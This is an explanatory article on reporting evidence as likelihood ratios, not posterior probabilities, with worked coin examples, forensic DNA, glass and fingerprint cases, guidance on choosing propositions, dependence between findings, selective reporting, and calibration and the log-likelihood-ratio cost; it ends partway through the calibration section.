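# Reporting likelihood ratios and prior-robust conclusions instead of posterior probabilities

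## What a likelihood ratio says and why report it without a posterior

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis. A ratio of 100 means the evidence is a hundred times as probable under the first hypothesis, and a ratio of 0.01 means it is a hundred times as probable under the second. Anyone who reports evidence can give this number instead of a judgement about how probable the hypothesis now is, and leave readers to combine it with what they already believed.

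Forensic science has the longest experience of reporting likelihood ratios instead of posteriors. Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology who criticize the practice, noted growing support for it, especially in Europe, in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, who defend it, replied in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) that American courts had heard likelihood ratios for over twenty years, mostly about DNA. Statisticians have also developed a second kind of report, which gives a conclusion and the range of starting beliefs under which it holds. With either kind, people who start from different beliefs can all use the same report.

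### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability a person gives to a hypothesis before considering some evidence is their prior probability, and the probability they give it afterwards is their posterior probability. The arithmetic that links the two is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so if there are only two candidates, a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

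posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio (LR) of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 9, which is a probability of 10/19, or about 53%. The table gives the posterior for three priors and three LRs.

| Prior | LR = 0.1 | LR = 10 | LR = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
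| 10% | 1.1% | 52.6% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 99.9% |

In the table, a person who began at 0.1% and met evidence with a ratio of 1,000 ends at 50%, and a person who began at 10% and met evidence with a ratio of 10 ends at 53%. If each reported only the posterior, a listener would think they had seen similar evidence, though the first person's was a hundred times as strong. A ratio of 1,000 sounds decisive, but it leaves the most sceptical of the three readers undecided. It takes the other two, and anyone else whose prior is at least 10%, to a posterior above 99%. Statisticians call a conclusion like this prior-robust, because it holds for every prior in a stated class.

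Reporting the change in probability ("this raises it by 25 points") is a poor substitute for reporting the likelihood ratio, because the same change can require evidence of very different strength. The British statistician I. J. Good made this case in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey of the subject. Moving from 50% to 75% requires a ratio of 3, while moving from 75% to 100% requires evidence that is impossible under the rival hypothesis. Adding 25 points to a prior of 90% would give 115%. Good started from the premise that only two things can bear on the strength of evidence about guilt: how probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty, and how probable it is if the accused is innocent. The prior is needed only afterwards, to calculate the posterior probability.

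Only the ratio of those two probabilities matters, not their absolute size. Suppose a coin lands heads four times in five tosses. The probability of four heads in any order is five times the probability of four heads in one particular order, whichever hypothesis about the coin is true, so the factor of five cancels and the likelihood ratio is the same for both. Good thought this a practical advantage in court, where the separate probabilities are often extremely small (he mentions figures below one in 10<sup>100</sup>) and a person can more easily judge the ratio directly.

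### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence, and his rule is that the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equal the final log-odds. The weight is positive for evidence that supports a hypothesis, negative for evidence against it, and zero when the ratio is 1.

The unit comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing, who worked with Good at Bletchley Park, used such scores to attack the German naval Enigma cipher. The codebreakers called the method Banburismus because they used stationery printed in Banbury, so Turing named a factor of ten a "ban" and a tenth of a ban a "deciban", by analogy with the decibel. In decibans, a ratio of 2 is about 3, a ratio of 4 about 6, a ratio of 10 exactly 10 and a ratio of 20 about 13. One deciban is a ratio of about 5 to 4, which Good took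 to be roughly the smallest difference in evidence that human judgement can detect.

Weights add this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Good (2003) gave the general rule in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*. The weight of two pieces together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second *given the first*. Evidence used a second time has zero weight, because a fact already taken into account is certain under both hypotheses.

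A correctly calculated likelihood ratio can also mislead by chance. Turing found that if the weight of evidence from an experiment is normally distributed across runs, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its mean. In Good's example, an experiment yields an average of 16 decibans in favour of the true hypothesis, a ratio of 40. One time in six it will yield less than 4 decibans, a ratio of 2.5, and about once in 740 it will yield a ratio of over 100 for the false hypothesis.

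### Two observers and one coin

The case for sharing likelihood ratios is clearest when several people hold different evidence about the same question. Salamon and Rayhawk's blog post *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* makes this case with a coin example. Jane and James both think the coin is 80% likely to be fair. They know that if it is unfair, it lands heads 75% of the time. Each tosses it five times and updates correctly.

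James sees four heads and a tail. The probability of his sequence is 0.75<sup>4</sup> × 0.25 = 0.079 if the coin is unfair and 0.5<sup>5</sup> = 0.031 if it is fair, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. His prior odds for an unfair coin were 1 to 4, so his posterior odds are 0.63, a probability of 39%. Jane has the same prior but sees five heads, which gives her a ratio of about 7.5 and a posterior of 65%. Averaging their posteriors gives 52%. The correct method is to multiply their ratios, which gives about 19, and then multiply by the prior odds of 1 to 4. The result is nearly 5 to 1, or 83%, which is higher than either posterior.

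Averaging posteriors gives an even odder result when the two observers agree. Suppose Jane had also seen four heads and a tail in separate tosses. Both would report a 39% probability that the coin is biased, and any average of their reports would also be 39%, which seems to confirm that the coin is probably fair. But the combined eight heads and two tails have a likelihood ratio of about 6.4, the product of two ratios of about 2.5, which raises the posterior to 62%. In decibans, where 0 is even odds, the prior is −6 and each set of tosses adds 4, so the total is −2 after one set and +2 after both.

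The average went wrong because both posteriors contain the same prior, which is against the unfair coin. Multiplying the two posterior odds together would be worse. It counts the prior twice and gives 29%, lower than either observer's figure, although all ten tosses together favour the unfair coin. A posterior does no harm if its author also states the prior, since the reader can divide it out, but people rarely state their priors in ordinary conversation. Salamon and Rayhawk give the example of a person who calls an acquaintance, Jack, moderately clever. The speaker may know Jack well and have found him so, in which case a listener who thinks Jack brilliant should think less highly of him. Or the speaker may have heard Jack make one brilliant remark and lowered their estimate because most people are not brilliant, in which case the same listener should think better of Jack.

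All this assumes that Jane and James watched separate tosses. If they had watched the same five, the joint ratio would be 2.5 and 39% would be correct. You can't detect such overlap from the ratios alone, so people who exchange ratios also need to know which data each one is based on.

### The expert's part and the reader's part

In court the same arithmetic supports a division of labour. A chemist who has compared glass fragments from a suspect's jacket with a broken window knows how often such a match turns up by chance. She does not know about the alibi or the eyewitness, and in most legal systems weighing them is not her job. The judge or jury hears that other evidence but does not know how often glass matches by chance. If she reports a likelihood ratio, the court can multiply its own odds, based on the rest of the evidence, by that ratio. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*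 (Lund and Iyer, 2022) collects several statements of this view from its proponents. In the bluntest, from Robertson and Vignaux in 1992, the expert tells the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times", whatever the court thinks the odds are on the rest of the evidence.

To give a posterior, the chemist would have to pick a prior, and Good's writings suggest that this is awkward. The initial probability of guilt is tiny if she treats the accused as a random inhabitant of the world, and much larger if she starts from the village where the crime took place. Raising the prior because the police have charged him would count some evidence twice, since their reasons for charging him overlap with the evidence the court is about to hear.

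This works only if the parties accept the same probabilities for the evidence under each hypothesis. Jane can use James's 2.5 because she accepts the 0.079 and the 0.031 behind it, and she has little reason to dispute them, since the two hypotheses themselves state how often the coin lands heads. A hypothesis such as "the coin is biased", with no figure for the bias, would not settle the probability of the evidence. Few claims that matter are as definite as Jane and James's hypotheses. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, a philosophical paper, argues that even "this coin is evenly weighted" fixes no probability for a run of heads without assumptions about who or what tosses it. Scientists agree on likelihoods because they share much background theory, so likelihoods differ from priors only in degree, in that more people share them. When people do share them and the two hypotheses are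 precise, a theorem in the paper guarantees that everyone who knew one of the two to be true would shift towards the same one on seeing the evidence, whatever their prior.

When people do not agree on the likelihoods, as often happens in arguments about AI catastrophe, a ratio is one person's opinion. The forum post *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* illustrates this with invented numbers on whether minimum wages are good for low-skilled workers. It gives a ratio of 1 to 3 for the theoretical arguments, 1.2 for an empirical paper and 5 for a survey of economists. Multiplied together, these come to 2, which raises a 50% prior to 67% and a 20% prior to 33%. A commenter asked why the survey should count for 5 rather than 10 or 20, and nobody in the discussion had a good answer. Another objection, that the three items are probably correlated, is just as serious.

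Lund and Iyer argue that Bayes' rule combines a person's prior with that same person's likelihood ratio, so it does not justify the forensic practice of putting an expert's ratio into a juror's equation. If two experts examine the same glass and report different ratios, the juror gets two different posteriors and no way to choose between them. A consistent juror would treat the expert's report as new evidence and ask how probable it is that this expert would report this ratio if the glass came from the window, and how probable if it did not. In their worked example, a juror with only vague expectations about the method barely changes their probability, however large the reported ratio.

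Gittelson and colleagues call this a straw man. They say everyone agrees that jurors must form their own ratio, and that the jury can accept, reject or modify the expert's after she has explained it and been cross-examined. So the two sides agree on the theory. But the charge goes too far, because in the 1992 formula quoted above the court does multiply by the expert's number, and Robertson co-wrote both that formula and the reply. In practice, a juror who knows nothing about glass will probably either adopt the expert's ratio or ignore it.

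If readers may not accept the reporter's probabilities, the reporter can give them the evidence itself. James can tell Jane "four heads and a tail", and she can apply any likelihoods she likes. Sharing raw evidence also works in some cases where multiplying likelihood ratios gives the wrong answer. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private, and the claim is that both coins landed heads, which has a prior of 25%. Each sees heads. That observation is certain if the claim is true and has a probability of one third if it is false, so each person has a likelihood ratio of 3. Combining both ratios with the prior gives a posterior of 75%, but if the two had told each other what they saw, they would have been certain. Multiplying the ratios fails because the observations are not independent if the claim is false, since one person's heads then rules out the other's.

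Passing on the data itself is often impractical. Salamon and Rayhawk put their pair in a crowded tavern with no pen and paper, where even five tosses are a nuisance to report. The data from a chemical analysis of glass would take far longer to pass on and would mean nothing to most of the people who received it. Lund and Iyer accept that jurors depend on experts to make such data usable. They want a record of how the expert's method has performed on samples of known origin, either alongside her opinion or in place of her ratio. A juror who can't interpret a mass spectrum can understand that analysts compared glass from two different manufacturers in 100 blind tests and never mistook one for the other.

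## Choosing the hypotheses and assigning the likelihood ratio

To work out a likelihood ratio, the chemist with the glass fragments needs two competing accounts of how the glass got there, which forensic scientists call propositions. She also needs to know enough about the case to judge how probable her findings are under each. In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline on how laboratories should choose propositions and assign these probabilities, and most of it applies to anyone who reports evidence as a likelihood ratio.

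### Two propositions and the background facts

In a criminal case one proposition usually comes from the prosecution and the other from the defence, and they must exclude each other. The strength of findings can't be assessed under one proposition alone. An examiner may truthfully write that the residue on a man's hands is consistent with his having fired a gun, but the residue might be just as probable if he had stood beside the gunman or ridden in a contaminated police car. Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers, call such a statement useless for weighing evidence until the examiner has considered an alternative. If the suspect gives no account, she can adopt the alternative that most reasonably reflects his position and warn that her likelihood ratio may change if he offers another. If she adopts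 no alternative, she should describe her findings without weighing them.

Both probabilities also depend on background facts, called conditioning information. In one of ENFSI's cases the police find a man beside a house with a smashed window and seize his clothes 40 minutes after the alarm went off. Glass falls off clothing, so the examiner should expect fewer fragments after 40 minutes than after five. She also needs to know how big the window was and how the burglar broke it. Her report has to list these facts, because a correction to any of them could change the ratio.

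Examiners should choose the propositions before they know the results. Suppose James, from the coin example, tosses a coin five times and only then proposes that someone rigged it to land in exactly the sequence he saw. That sequence has a probability of 1 if he is right and 1/32 if the coin is fair, so the LR is 32, and any other sequence would also have given 32. A reader can offset this with a very low prior for that rigging, but only if the reader knows that James proposed it after seeing the tosses. ENFSI therefore asks examiners, before they examine anything, to write down the possible findings and their probabilities under each proposition to at least an order of magnitude. If the examiner already knows the results, a colleague who doesn't know them can do this instead.

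Examiners can also inflate a likelihood ratio by choosing a weak alternative hypothesis. ENFSI warns that "he has nothing to do with it" may give the largest ratio available, because it allows no innocent way for the suspect to have picked up the material. If the suspect has offered an innocent explanation, that is the alternative to test.

### Source, activity and offence

Forensic scientists sort propositions into levels. A source-level proposition is about where material came from ("the blood is Mr S's"), and an activity-level proposition is about what somebody did ("Mr S smashed the window"). An offence-level proposition is about the crime itself ("Mr S committed the burglary"), and examiners leave propositions at this level to the court. There is also a sub-source level, for DNA that examiners can compare with a person's profile but can't attribute to a particular stain or body fluid.

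Champod and colleagues illustrate the difference with a burglary, simplified from a real one. Someone smashed the window of a phone shop with a hammer and left the hammer behind. The police arrested Mr S that night. He said he had been in the area, had got a nosebleed in a pub fight and had broken some bottles, and that he must have met the real burglar. The examiner reported three ratios.

| Finding | Proposition | Rival | LR |
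|---|---|---|---|
| Blood on the window frame | It is Mr S's | It is an unknown unrelated person's | Over 1 billion |
| DNA on the hammer | Mr S handled the hammer | Someone else did, and Mr S's DNA got there indirectly | About 400 |
| Glass on clothing | Mr S broke the window | He had nothing to do with it | About 2,000 |

The DNA on the hammer may match Mr S as closely as the blood does. Its likelihood ratio is only 400 because, under the rival hypothesis, the DNA is his but arrived on, say, the burglar's glove. That is improbable, but far more likely than one in a billion. Applying the billion to the question of who smashed the window would ignore the innocent ways his DNA could have reached the hammer.

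A person's DNA can reach a crime scene without the person going there. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025), a chapter of a manual for US judges, describes a man whose DNA was on the fingernails of someone found dead at home after a robbery. He had been in hospital at the time of the killing. Police and prosecutors concluded that paramedics who had treated him three hours earlier had probably carried his DNA to the victim on a pulse oximeter, a device that clips to the finger. A very large likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that the DNA was his would have been correct, but a jury that took it as the strength of the evidence that he was the killer could have wrongly convicted him.

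Examiners often know how rare a DNA profile is but very little about how DNA moves around. ENFSI rejects answering the source question just because it is the one they can answer. Its example is a man accused of sexually assaulting a woman with his fingers, who says her DNA got onto his hands through ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes that the DNA is hers, so a huge ratio for that claim doesn't help decide between the two accounts, and a jury could mistake it for overwhelming evidence of assault. An examiner with no basis for activity-level probabilities cannot report a ratio for how the DNA got there.

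The same findings can favour opposite sides at source level and activity level. ENFSI describes a double-glazed window made from two distinguishable sheets of glass. The suspect has two fragments that match one sheet and none that match the other. At source level, the fragments support the window as their source. But a man who kicked it in should have many fragments from both sheets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this result has a probability of 1% if he kicked it in, and that 2% of people with no connection to the break-in would have a couple of such fragments on their clothes. The activity-level LR is then 0.5, which slightly favours the suspect.

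Source-level hypotheses are enough when identifying the source of a trace also establishes the activity that left it. ENFSI's example is a large fresh bloodstain at a burglar's point of entry, when the suspect says he has never been in the building. If the blood is his, the court doesn't need an expert to explain how it got there.

### A stranger or a brother

Even at source level, the likelihood ratio depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. A forensic DNA profile records short repeated sequences at a number of places on the chromosomes, called loci. A person has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, and an allele's type is usually its number of repeats. In an exercise from University of Washington teaching slides, a stain and a suspect both have two copies of an allele with a population frequency of 4%. The answers below are not corrected for shared ancestry within populations.

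| Rival source of the stain | Probability of the same two alleles | LR |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated person | 0.16% | 625 |
| Half-brother | 2.08% | 48 |
| Full brother | 27.04% | 3.7 |
| Identical twin | 100% | 1 |

To match, the unrelated person must have the allele twice by chance, which has a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. A full brother has a one in four chance of inheriting the same two copies as the suspect, in which case he matches for certain. He has a one in two chance of sharing one copy, and then the other must match by chance (4%). In the remaining one in four cases he shares neither and is no more likely to match than an unrelated person. The brother's total probability of matching is 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.0004 = 0.2704.

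The gap between the LR against an unrelated rival and the LR against a brother widens with every locus. DNA-VIEW's *Realistic matching odds* puts the odds against a chance match at about 10<sup>14</sup> for a typical US profile if the rival is unrelated to the suspect, and at perhaps 10<sup>6</sup> if he is the suspect's brother. However rare the alleles, a brother has at least a one-in-four chance of matching at each locus, so the LR against him can't exceed 256 at four loci or about 4 billion at sixteen. A partial profile may therefore be overwhelming evidence that the source wasn't a stranger, yet leave real doubt about a brother. Kaye cites *McDaniel v. Brown*, which reached the US Supreme Court, as a case with conflicting calculations of the probability that an untested brother would match. If the brother can be found, testing him is better than calculating that probability.

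Most reports name "an unrelated person" as the alternative to the suspect. Milot, Baechler and Crispino (2019), in *Must the random man be unrelated?*, object that this seems to exclude the suspect's relatives, when the examiner usually knows nothing about them. They prefer "an unknown person", and argue that the ordinary match probability already averages over every degree of kinship. They checked this for populations of various sizes, and allowing for unknown siblings changed the match probability by less than 0.1%, even in a population of only 100 people.

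The wording is sensible, but that calculation covers one locus, and the result doesn't carry over to a whole profile. With DNA-VIEW's figures and ten million possible sources, one of them a brother, the brother contributes 10<sup>-6</sup> divided by ten million, or 10<sup>-13</sup>, to the average match probability. All the strangers together contribute 10<sup>-14</sup>, a tenth as much. So an examiner who widens the rival hypothesis to "anyone else" should work out the brother's share separately, which requires judging how probable the brother is as the source compared with each stranger.

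### When both hypotheses may be false

The two hypotheses need not cover every possibility. If James's coin lands heads ten times out of ten, the result is 58 times as probable for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as for a fair one. But it is 18 times as probable for a two-headed coin as for the 75% coin. The ratio of 58 is still correct, and it still multiplies the odds between the 75% coin and the fair one. Those odds can't be converted to a probability, though, because the conversion assumes there is no third hypothesis.

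DNA matches have the same gap. Kaye lists four explanations for a match: the defendant is the source, a relative is, a stranger with the same profile is, or the laboratory made a mistake. The usual LR compares the defendant with a stranger. Suppose the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons. The LR for "he is the source" against "he is not" then can't exceed 10,000, even if only one person in a billion shares the profile. There is no agreed figure for that error rate. Some commentators would estimate it from proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples of known origin. Others think there are too few tests and doubt that an industry-wide average applies to a particular laboratory. Kaye notes that 100 tests without an error are still compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. That rate is a worst case, not an estimate, and would limit the LR to about 33.

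A reporter who knows of a serious third explanation can add it and give the probability of the findings under each of the three, so readers can calculate whichever ratio they need. ENFSI allows several pairs of propositions in one report for this reason. A reporter who can't assign the third probability should at least name the omitted explanation in the report.

### The numbers behind a single-source DNA match

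After fixing the propositions, the examiner assigns two probabilities. For an unmixed bloodstain with plenty of DNA, the probability of a match if the suspect left it is close to 1. Almost all the effort goes into assigning the denominator, the probability that someone else would match.

In Kaye's example, one allele makes up 10% of all copies at a locus in the population and another makes up 50%. A person can get the first from the mother and the second from the father, or the reverse, so the proportion of people with both is 2 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 10%, and the LR at that locus is 10. The examiner repeats this at each locus and multiplies the LRs. A profile frequency of one in a billion is therefore calculated from modest counts of single alleles, not from counts of whole profiles. The calculation assumes that loci are independent, which geneticists have tested extensively.

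The counts are often small. The British Forensic Science Regulator's *Allele frequency databases and reporting guidance for the DNA (short tandem repeat)* lists samples of 2,550 alleles for the White population, 770 for the Black population and only 110 for the Middle Eastern and North African one, against a target of 400. Many of the donors were students and police officers rather than randomly chosen members of the public. Examiners adjust the frequencies for the size of the sample. They also allow for shared ancestry, because an allele found in the suspect is somewhat more probable in other members of the same community. The regulator sets this allowance, which geneticists write as F<sub>ST</sub>, at 0.03. Under the standard formula it raises the match probability for two 10% alleles from 2% to about 3%, so the LR falls from 50 to 34. Over sixteen such loci, the LR falls by a factor of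 about 500.

Examiners must also choose the population, which logically should be that of the possible alternative sources, not the suspect's. Many calculate the ratio for each major group and report the smallest. Others use the suspect's own group with the 0.03 allowance. In the regulator's simulations of unmixed profiles, this gave a lower LR than any other group's uncorrected figure more than 99.9% of the time. British examiners then cap the reported LR at one billion, although the smallest LR for a full profile of 15 loci is around 10<sup>12</sup>. Each of these choices lowers the ratio, so the reported number is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

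### Mixed samples and genotyping software

A swab from a door handle may hold DNA from several people. The laboratory's instrument shows a peak for each allele, roughly proportional in height to the amount of DNA, but the peaks don't show which alleles belong to the same person. Probabilistic genotyping software, such as STRmix, considers the possible combinations of contributors and weights each one by how well it explains the peaks.

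A simplified case shows how the weights affect the ratio. Four peaks, A, B, C and D, appear at one locus in a mixture from two people, and each allele has a frequency of 10%. The suspect has A and B. The propositions are that he and an unknown person contributed, or that two unknown people did. The alleles can be divided between two people in three ways: AB with CD, AC with BD, or AD with BC. If the suspect contributed, only AB with CD is possible, and the probability that the unknown person has C and D is 2%. If two unknown people contributed, each division has a probability of 2 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.08%. If the three weights add up to 1, the LR is the weight on AB with CD, times 2%, divided by 0.08%, or 25 times that weight.

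If all the peaks are the same height, each division gets a weight of a third and the LR is about 8. If A and B are tall and C and D are short, nearly all the weight falls on AB with CD, and the LR approaches 25. If A and C are tall instead, the weight on AB with CD might be 1%, which gives an LR of 0.25, evidence that the suspect did not contribute. An unmixed AB stain would give an LR of 50, so mixing reduces the LR at this locus by at least half, even with very clear peaks.

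The software does this at every locus and also allows for alleles that are missing because there was too little DNA, and for small false peaks created by the copying process. It uses the same allele frequencies as the calculation for an unmixed sample. Laboratories also test samples of known composition to measure how much peak heights vary and how often alleles go missing, and the software uses those results too. The analyst still has to judge some inputs, such as the number of contributors. The calculation above assumed two, and a third would allow many more ways to divide the same peaks. STRmix also lets the user enter the average number of children per family, so that the unknown contributors can include a realistic number of the suspect's relatives.

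### When the examiner relies on judgement

No database exists for many kinds of evidence. ENFSI gives the example of a bag of heroin thrown from a car during a police chase. Officers arrested the three occupants, and one officer, Officer P, then went back, put on new gloves and picked up the bag. The main DNA profile on it matched Mr J, one of the three occupants. All three denied handling the bag and said that any matching DNA must have come from their contact with Officer P.

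The examiner put the probability of finding Mr J's DNA at 0.3 if he had handled the bag. In published experiments, about 30% of people who held a plastic tube for ten seconds left a usable profile, and 30% of samples from fired guns yielded one. If someone else had handled the bag, four things had to happen for Mr J's DNA to be found.

| Event | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mr J's DNA gets onto the officer's hand | 0.5 | The handling experiments, raised because an arrest involves more contact |
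| It gets from the hand to the outside of a glove | 0.2 | One experiment, unpublished at the time, on contact with hands, a face and underwear |
| It gets from the glove to the bag | 0.01 | Two studies, which showed DNA being lost at each transfer or not detected at all |
| The real handler leaves no usable DNA | 0.7 | The handling experiments |

The product is 0.0007, and 0.3 divided by 0.0007 is about 430, which the examiner reported as 400.

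The step from glove to bag has the least data behind it and the most influence on the LR. Assigning it a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.01 would give an LR of 43, and 0.001 would give about 4,300. ENFSI recommends that examiners try out different values in this way. It lets them base a probability on personal judgement, but they must state it as a number, not a word such as "rare", and keep a record of their reasons that others can inspect. Only tests on known cases can show whether the examiner's numbers tend to be right.

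I think the report's choice of rival hypothesis is a worse problem, and changing the four numbers would not fix it. The bag had been in a car with Mr J, so his DNA could have reached it from a seat, or from the hand of whichever companion threw it, without Officer P being involved. If such a transfer had a probability of even 2%, the LR would drop from 400 to about 15. The defence had not raised this possibility, and 400 is a fair LR for the defence's actual claim, but it is a poor measure of how strongly the DNA shows that Mr J handled the bag.

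### Combining several pieces of evidence

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the findings are independent under each hypothesis, and the most extreme violation is a finding that repeats an earlier one. Suppose a swab from a bloodstain gives a partial profile that matches the suspect and one stranger in 1,000, so the LR is 1,000. A second swab from the same stain also matches, and multiplying the two LRs gives a million. But after the first match, the second swab would match whether the blood came from the suspect or from a stranger who shares the profile, so its LR is 1 and the total remains 1,000. A reader with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 should reach a posterior probability of 9%, but multiplying would give 99%.

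The second swab has some value if the rival hypothesis includes laboratory mistakes. Say each swab also has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of a mix-up that produces a false match. One matching swab then has an LR of about 500, since a coincidence and a mix-up are equally probable. Two separate mix-ups are very improbable, which leaves coincidence as the main rival explanation for two matching swabs, so the second swab only doubles the LR to about 1,000 instead of multiplying it by 500.

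Findings can be independent under one rival hypothesis but not under another. Two of the loci in standard British DNA profiles lie close together on chromosome 12. The Forensic Science Regulator accepts multiplying their likelihood ratios when the rival hypothesis is that an unrelated person left the DNA, because studies have found no detectable association between the two loci in the general population. Brothers, however, tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of chromosome together, so a brother who matches at one of these loci is more likely to match at the other. When the rival hypothesis involves a sibling, the regulator allows examiners to drop one of the two loci, although some geneticists object to discarding data.

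Dependence is harder to spot when it comes from someone's account of events. In the phone-shop burglary, the hammer had an LR of 400 and the glass 2,000, which multiply to 800,000. The two ratios address different questions, since a person can handle a hammer without breaking a window with it. Even if they addressed the same question, the findings could be dependent if Mr S met the real burglar, as he claims, because one meeting could have put his DNA on the burglar's glove and the burglar's glass on his clothes.

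As an invented example, suppose the meeting is the only innocent explanation for either finding and has a probability of 1% if Mr S is innocent. Suppose also that the DNA finding has a probability of 0.3 if he is guilty, and the glass finding 0.8. To produce the reported ratios, the meeting must have a 7.5% chance of transferring the DNA and a 4% chance of transferring the glass. Both findings together then have a probability of 0.01 × 0.075 × 0.04, or 0.00003, if he is innocent, and 0.24 if he is guilty. The combined LR is 8,000, a hundredth of the product of the two separate LRs. Multiplying them counts the 1% probability of the meeting twice, although the meeting needs to happen only once.

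### Findings left out of the report

A ratio is also misleading when the reporter chooses which findings to include. James's four heads and a tail had an LR of about 2.5 for the unfair coin. If he leaves out the tail, the four heads alone give 5. If he keeps tossing until he has four heads and reports only those, the report has an LR of 1, because either coin would eventually produce the same report. If he reports every toss, his reason for stopping doesn't affect the LR. ENFSI therefore wants examiners to evaluate all their results, including the fragments and fibres that did not match.

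In *Phantom Evidence*, a preprint on false positives in science that uses generative AI, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) calculate how reporting only the best of many attempts lowers the LR. In their illustrative example, a convincing result appears 90% of the time if a claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false, an LR of 45. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses and reports only the best, the probability of at least one convincing result when the claim is false rises to 33%, so the LR is at most 3. Kamitani and Shirakawa worry that generative AI makes the extra attempts almost effortless. The full record could even be overwhelming evidence against the claim if only one of the 20 independent analyses succeeded, since each should succeed 90% of the time if the claim is true. Real analyses of one dataset are rarely independent, so the evidence against the claim would be weaker in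 practice, but a reader who hears only about the success can't tell whether the full record supports the claim.

### Evidence already in the prior

Readers who raise their prior because the police have charged someone count evidence twice. Suppose the police search a DNA database with a partial profile that one person in 10,000 shares, and they charge the man it matches on that evidence alone. If about 100,000 people could have committed the crime, the prior odds are roughly 1 to 100,000, and the match raises them to 1 to 10, or about 9%. A juror who assumes that the police had some reason to charge him may start from even odds, and multiplying those by 10,000 gives 99.99%. That juror has counted the match twice, because it was the reason for the charge.

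The examiner can cause the same error. Suppose she would give a smudged fingermark an LR of 20 on the mark alone, but she knows that the suspect has confessed and settles on 200. The jury multiplies by 200 and then weighs the confession as well. She should leave the confession out of her calculation, because it doesn't change how often a stranger's finger would leave a similar mark. She should include the 40 minutes between the alarm and the seizure of the clothes, because that delay changes how much glass she should expect to find. The jury may also know about the delay, but that is harmless because she used it to interpret the glass, not as further evidence of guilt.

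## Checking a likelihood ratio, and whether it needs a range

In the heroin case, nobody can check the examiner's figure of 400 directly, because that would mean knowing who handled the bag. A laboratory can still check a method by running it on many samples of known origin and seeing whether the LRs are about the right size. This is possible for glass, voices and fingerprints, but not for questions such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because there are no past cases with known answers.

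### Tests with known answers

A laboratory with fragments from several hundred windows can check its method by running it on pairs from the same window and pairs from different windows, then comparing the LRs with the truth. Lund and Iyer built a similar collection for fingerprints, using software that generated 10,000 artificial fingers. They made two impressions of each and distorted one to look like a crime-scene mark. A matching program then scored the similarity of 10,000 pairs from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. A score of 20 was about ten times as common among same-finger pairs as among different-finger pairs, which gives an LR of about 10. The LR for a score of 13 was about 1, because that score was about equally common in both groups.

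Test samples should resemble those from real cases, because a method that compares voices well in studio recordings may do badly on a noisy phone line. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), on judging whether two texts have the same author, recommends test pairs that match the conditions of the case as closely as possible. Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) make the same recommendation for forensic methods in general in *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, which explains a new international standard. Data from real conditions are often scarce, as van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) point out in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, so some laboratories have to test in two stages, using laboratory-made samples in one.

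### Calibration

A method is calibrated if LRs of a given size occur as often under each hypothesis as their size implies. For example, an LR of 20 should occur 20 times as often when the first hypothesis is true as when the second is (*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones*, 2025). Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 same-window pairs and 1,000 different-window pairs, and 100 of the same-window pairs get an LR of about 20. If the method is calibrated, about five of the different-window pairs should get that LR too. If 25 do, the LR should be about 4 instead of 20, and the method overstates the evidence.

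Calibration also limits how often a method can be badly wrong. If a method is calibrated, LRs of 1,000 or more are at least 1,000 times as common among same-window pairs as among different-window pairs. They can't occur in more than 100% of same-window pairs, so they occur in at most 0.1% of different-window pairs. A laboratory that finds five such LRs among 1,000 different-window pairs has good reason to distrust the method.

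Nobody can check very large LRs this way, because by the same arithmetic a laboratory would need billions of comparisons to find out whether misleading LRs of a billion are as rare as they should be. In Lund and Iyer's fingerprint data, no different-finger pair scored above 36. Dividing the two frequencies at a score of 37 means dividing by zero, so the data give a lower limit on the LR but no upper limit.

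A calibrated method may still be useless. A method that reports an LR of 1 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, because that LR is equally common in both groups.

### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Brümmer and du Preez proposed a score for speaker-recognition software that measures both calibration and usefulness. Forensic scientists call it the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1/LR) over cases where the first hypothesis is true + mean of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + LR) over cases where the second is true]

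Lower is better, and a perfect method scores 0. Here are six invented glass comparisons.

| Truth | LR | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same window | 100 | 0.01 |
| Same window | 10 | 0.14 |
| Same window | 2 | 0.58 |
| Different windows | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Different windows | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Different windows | 0.01 | 0.01 |

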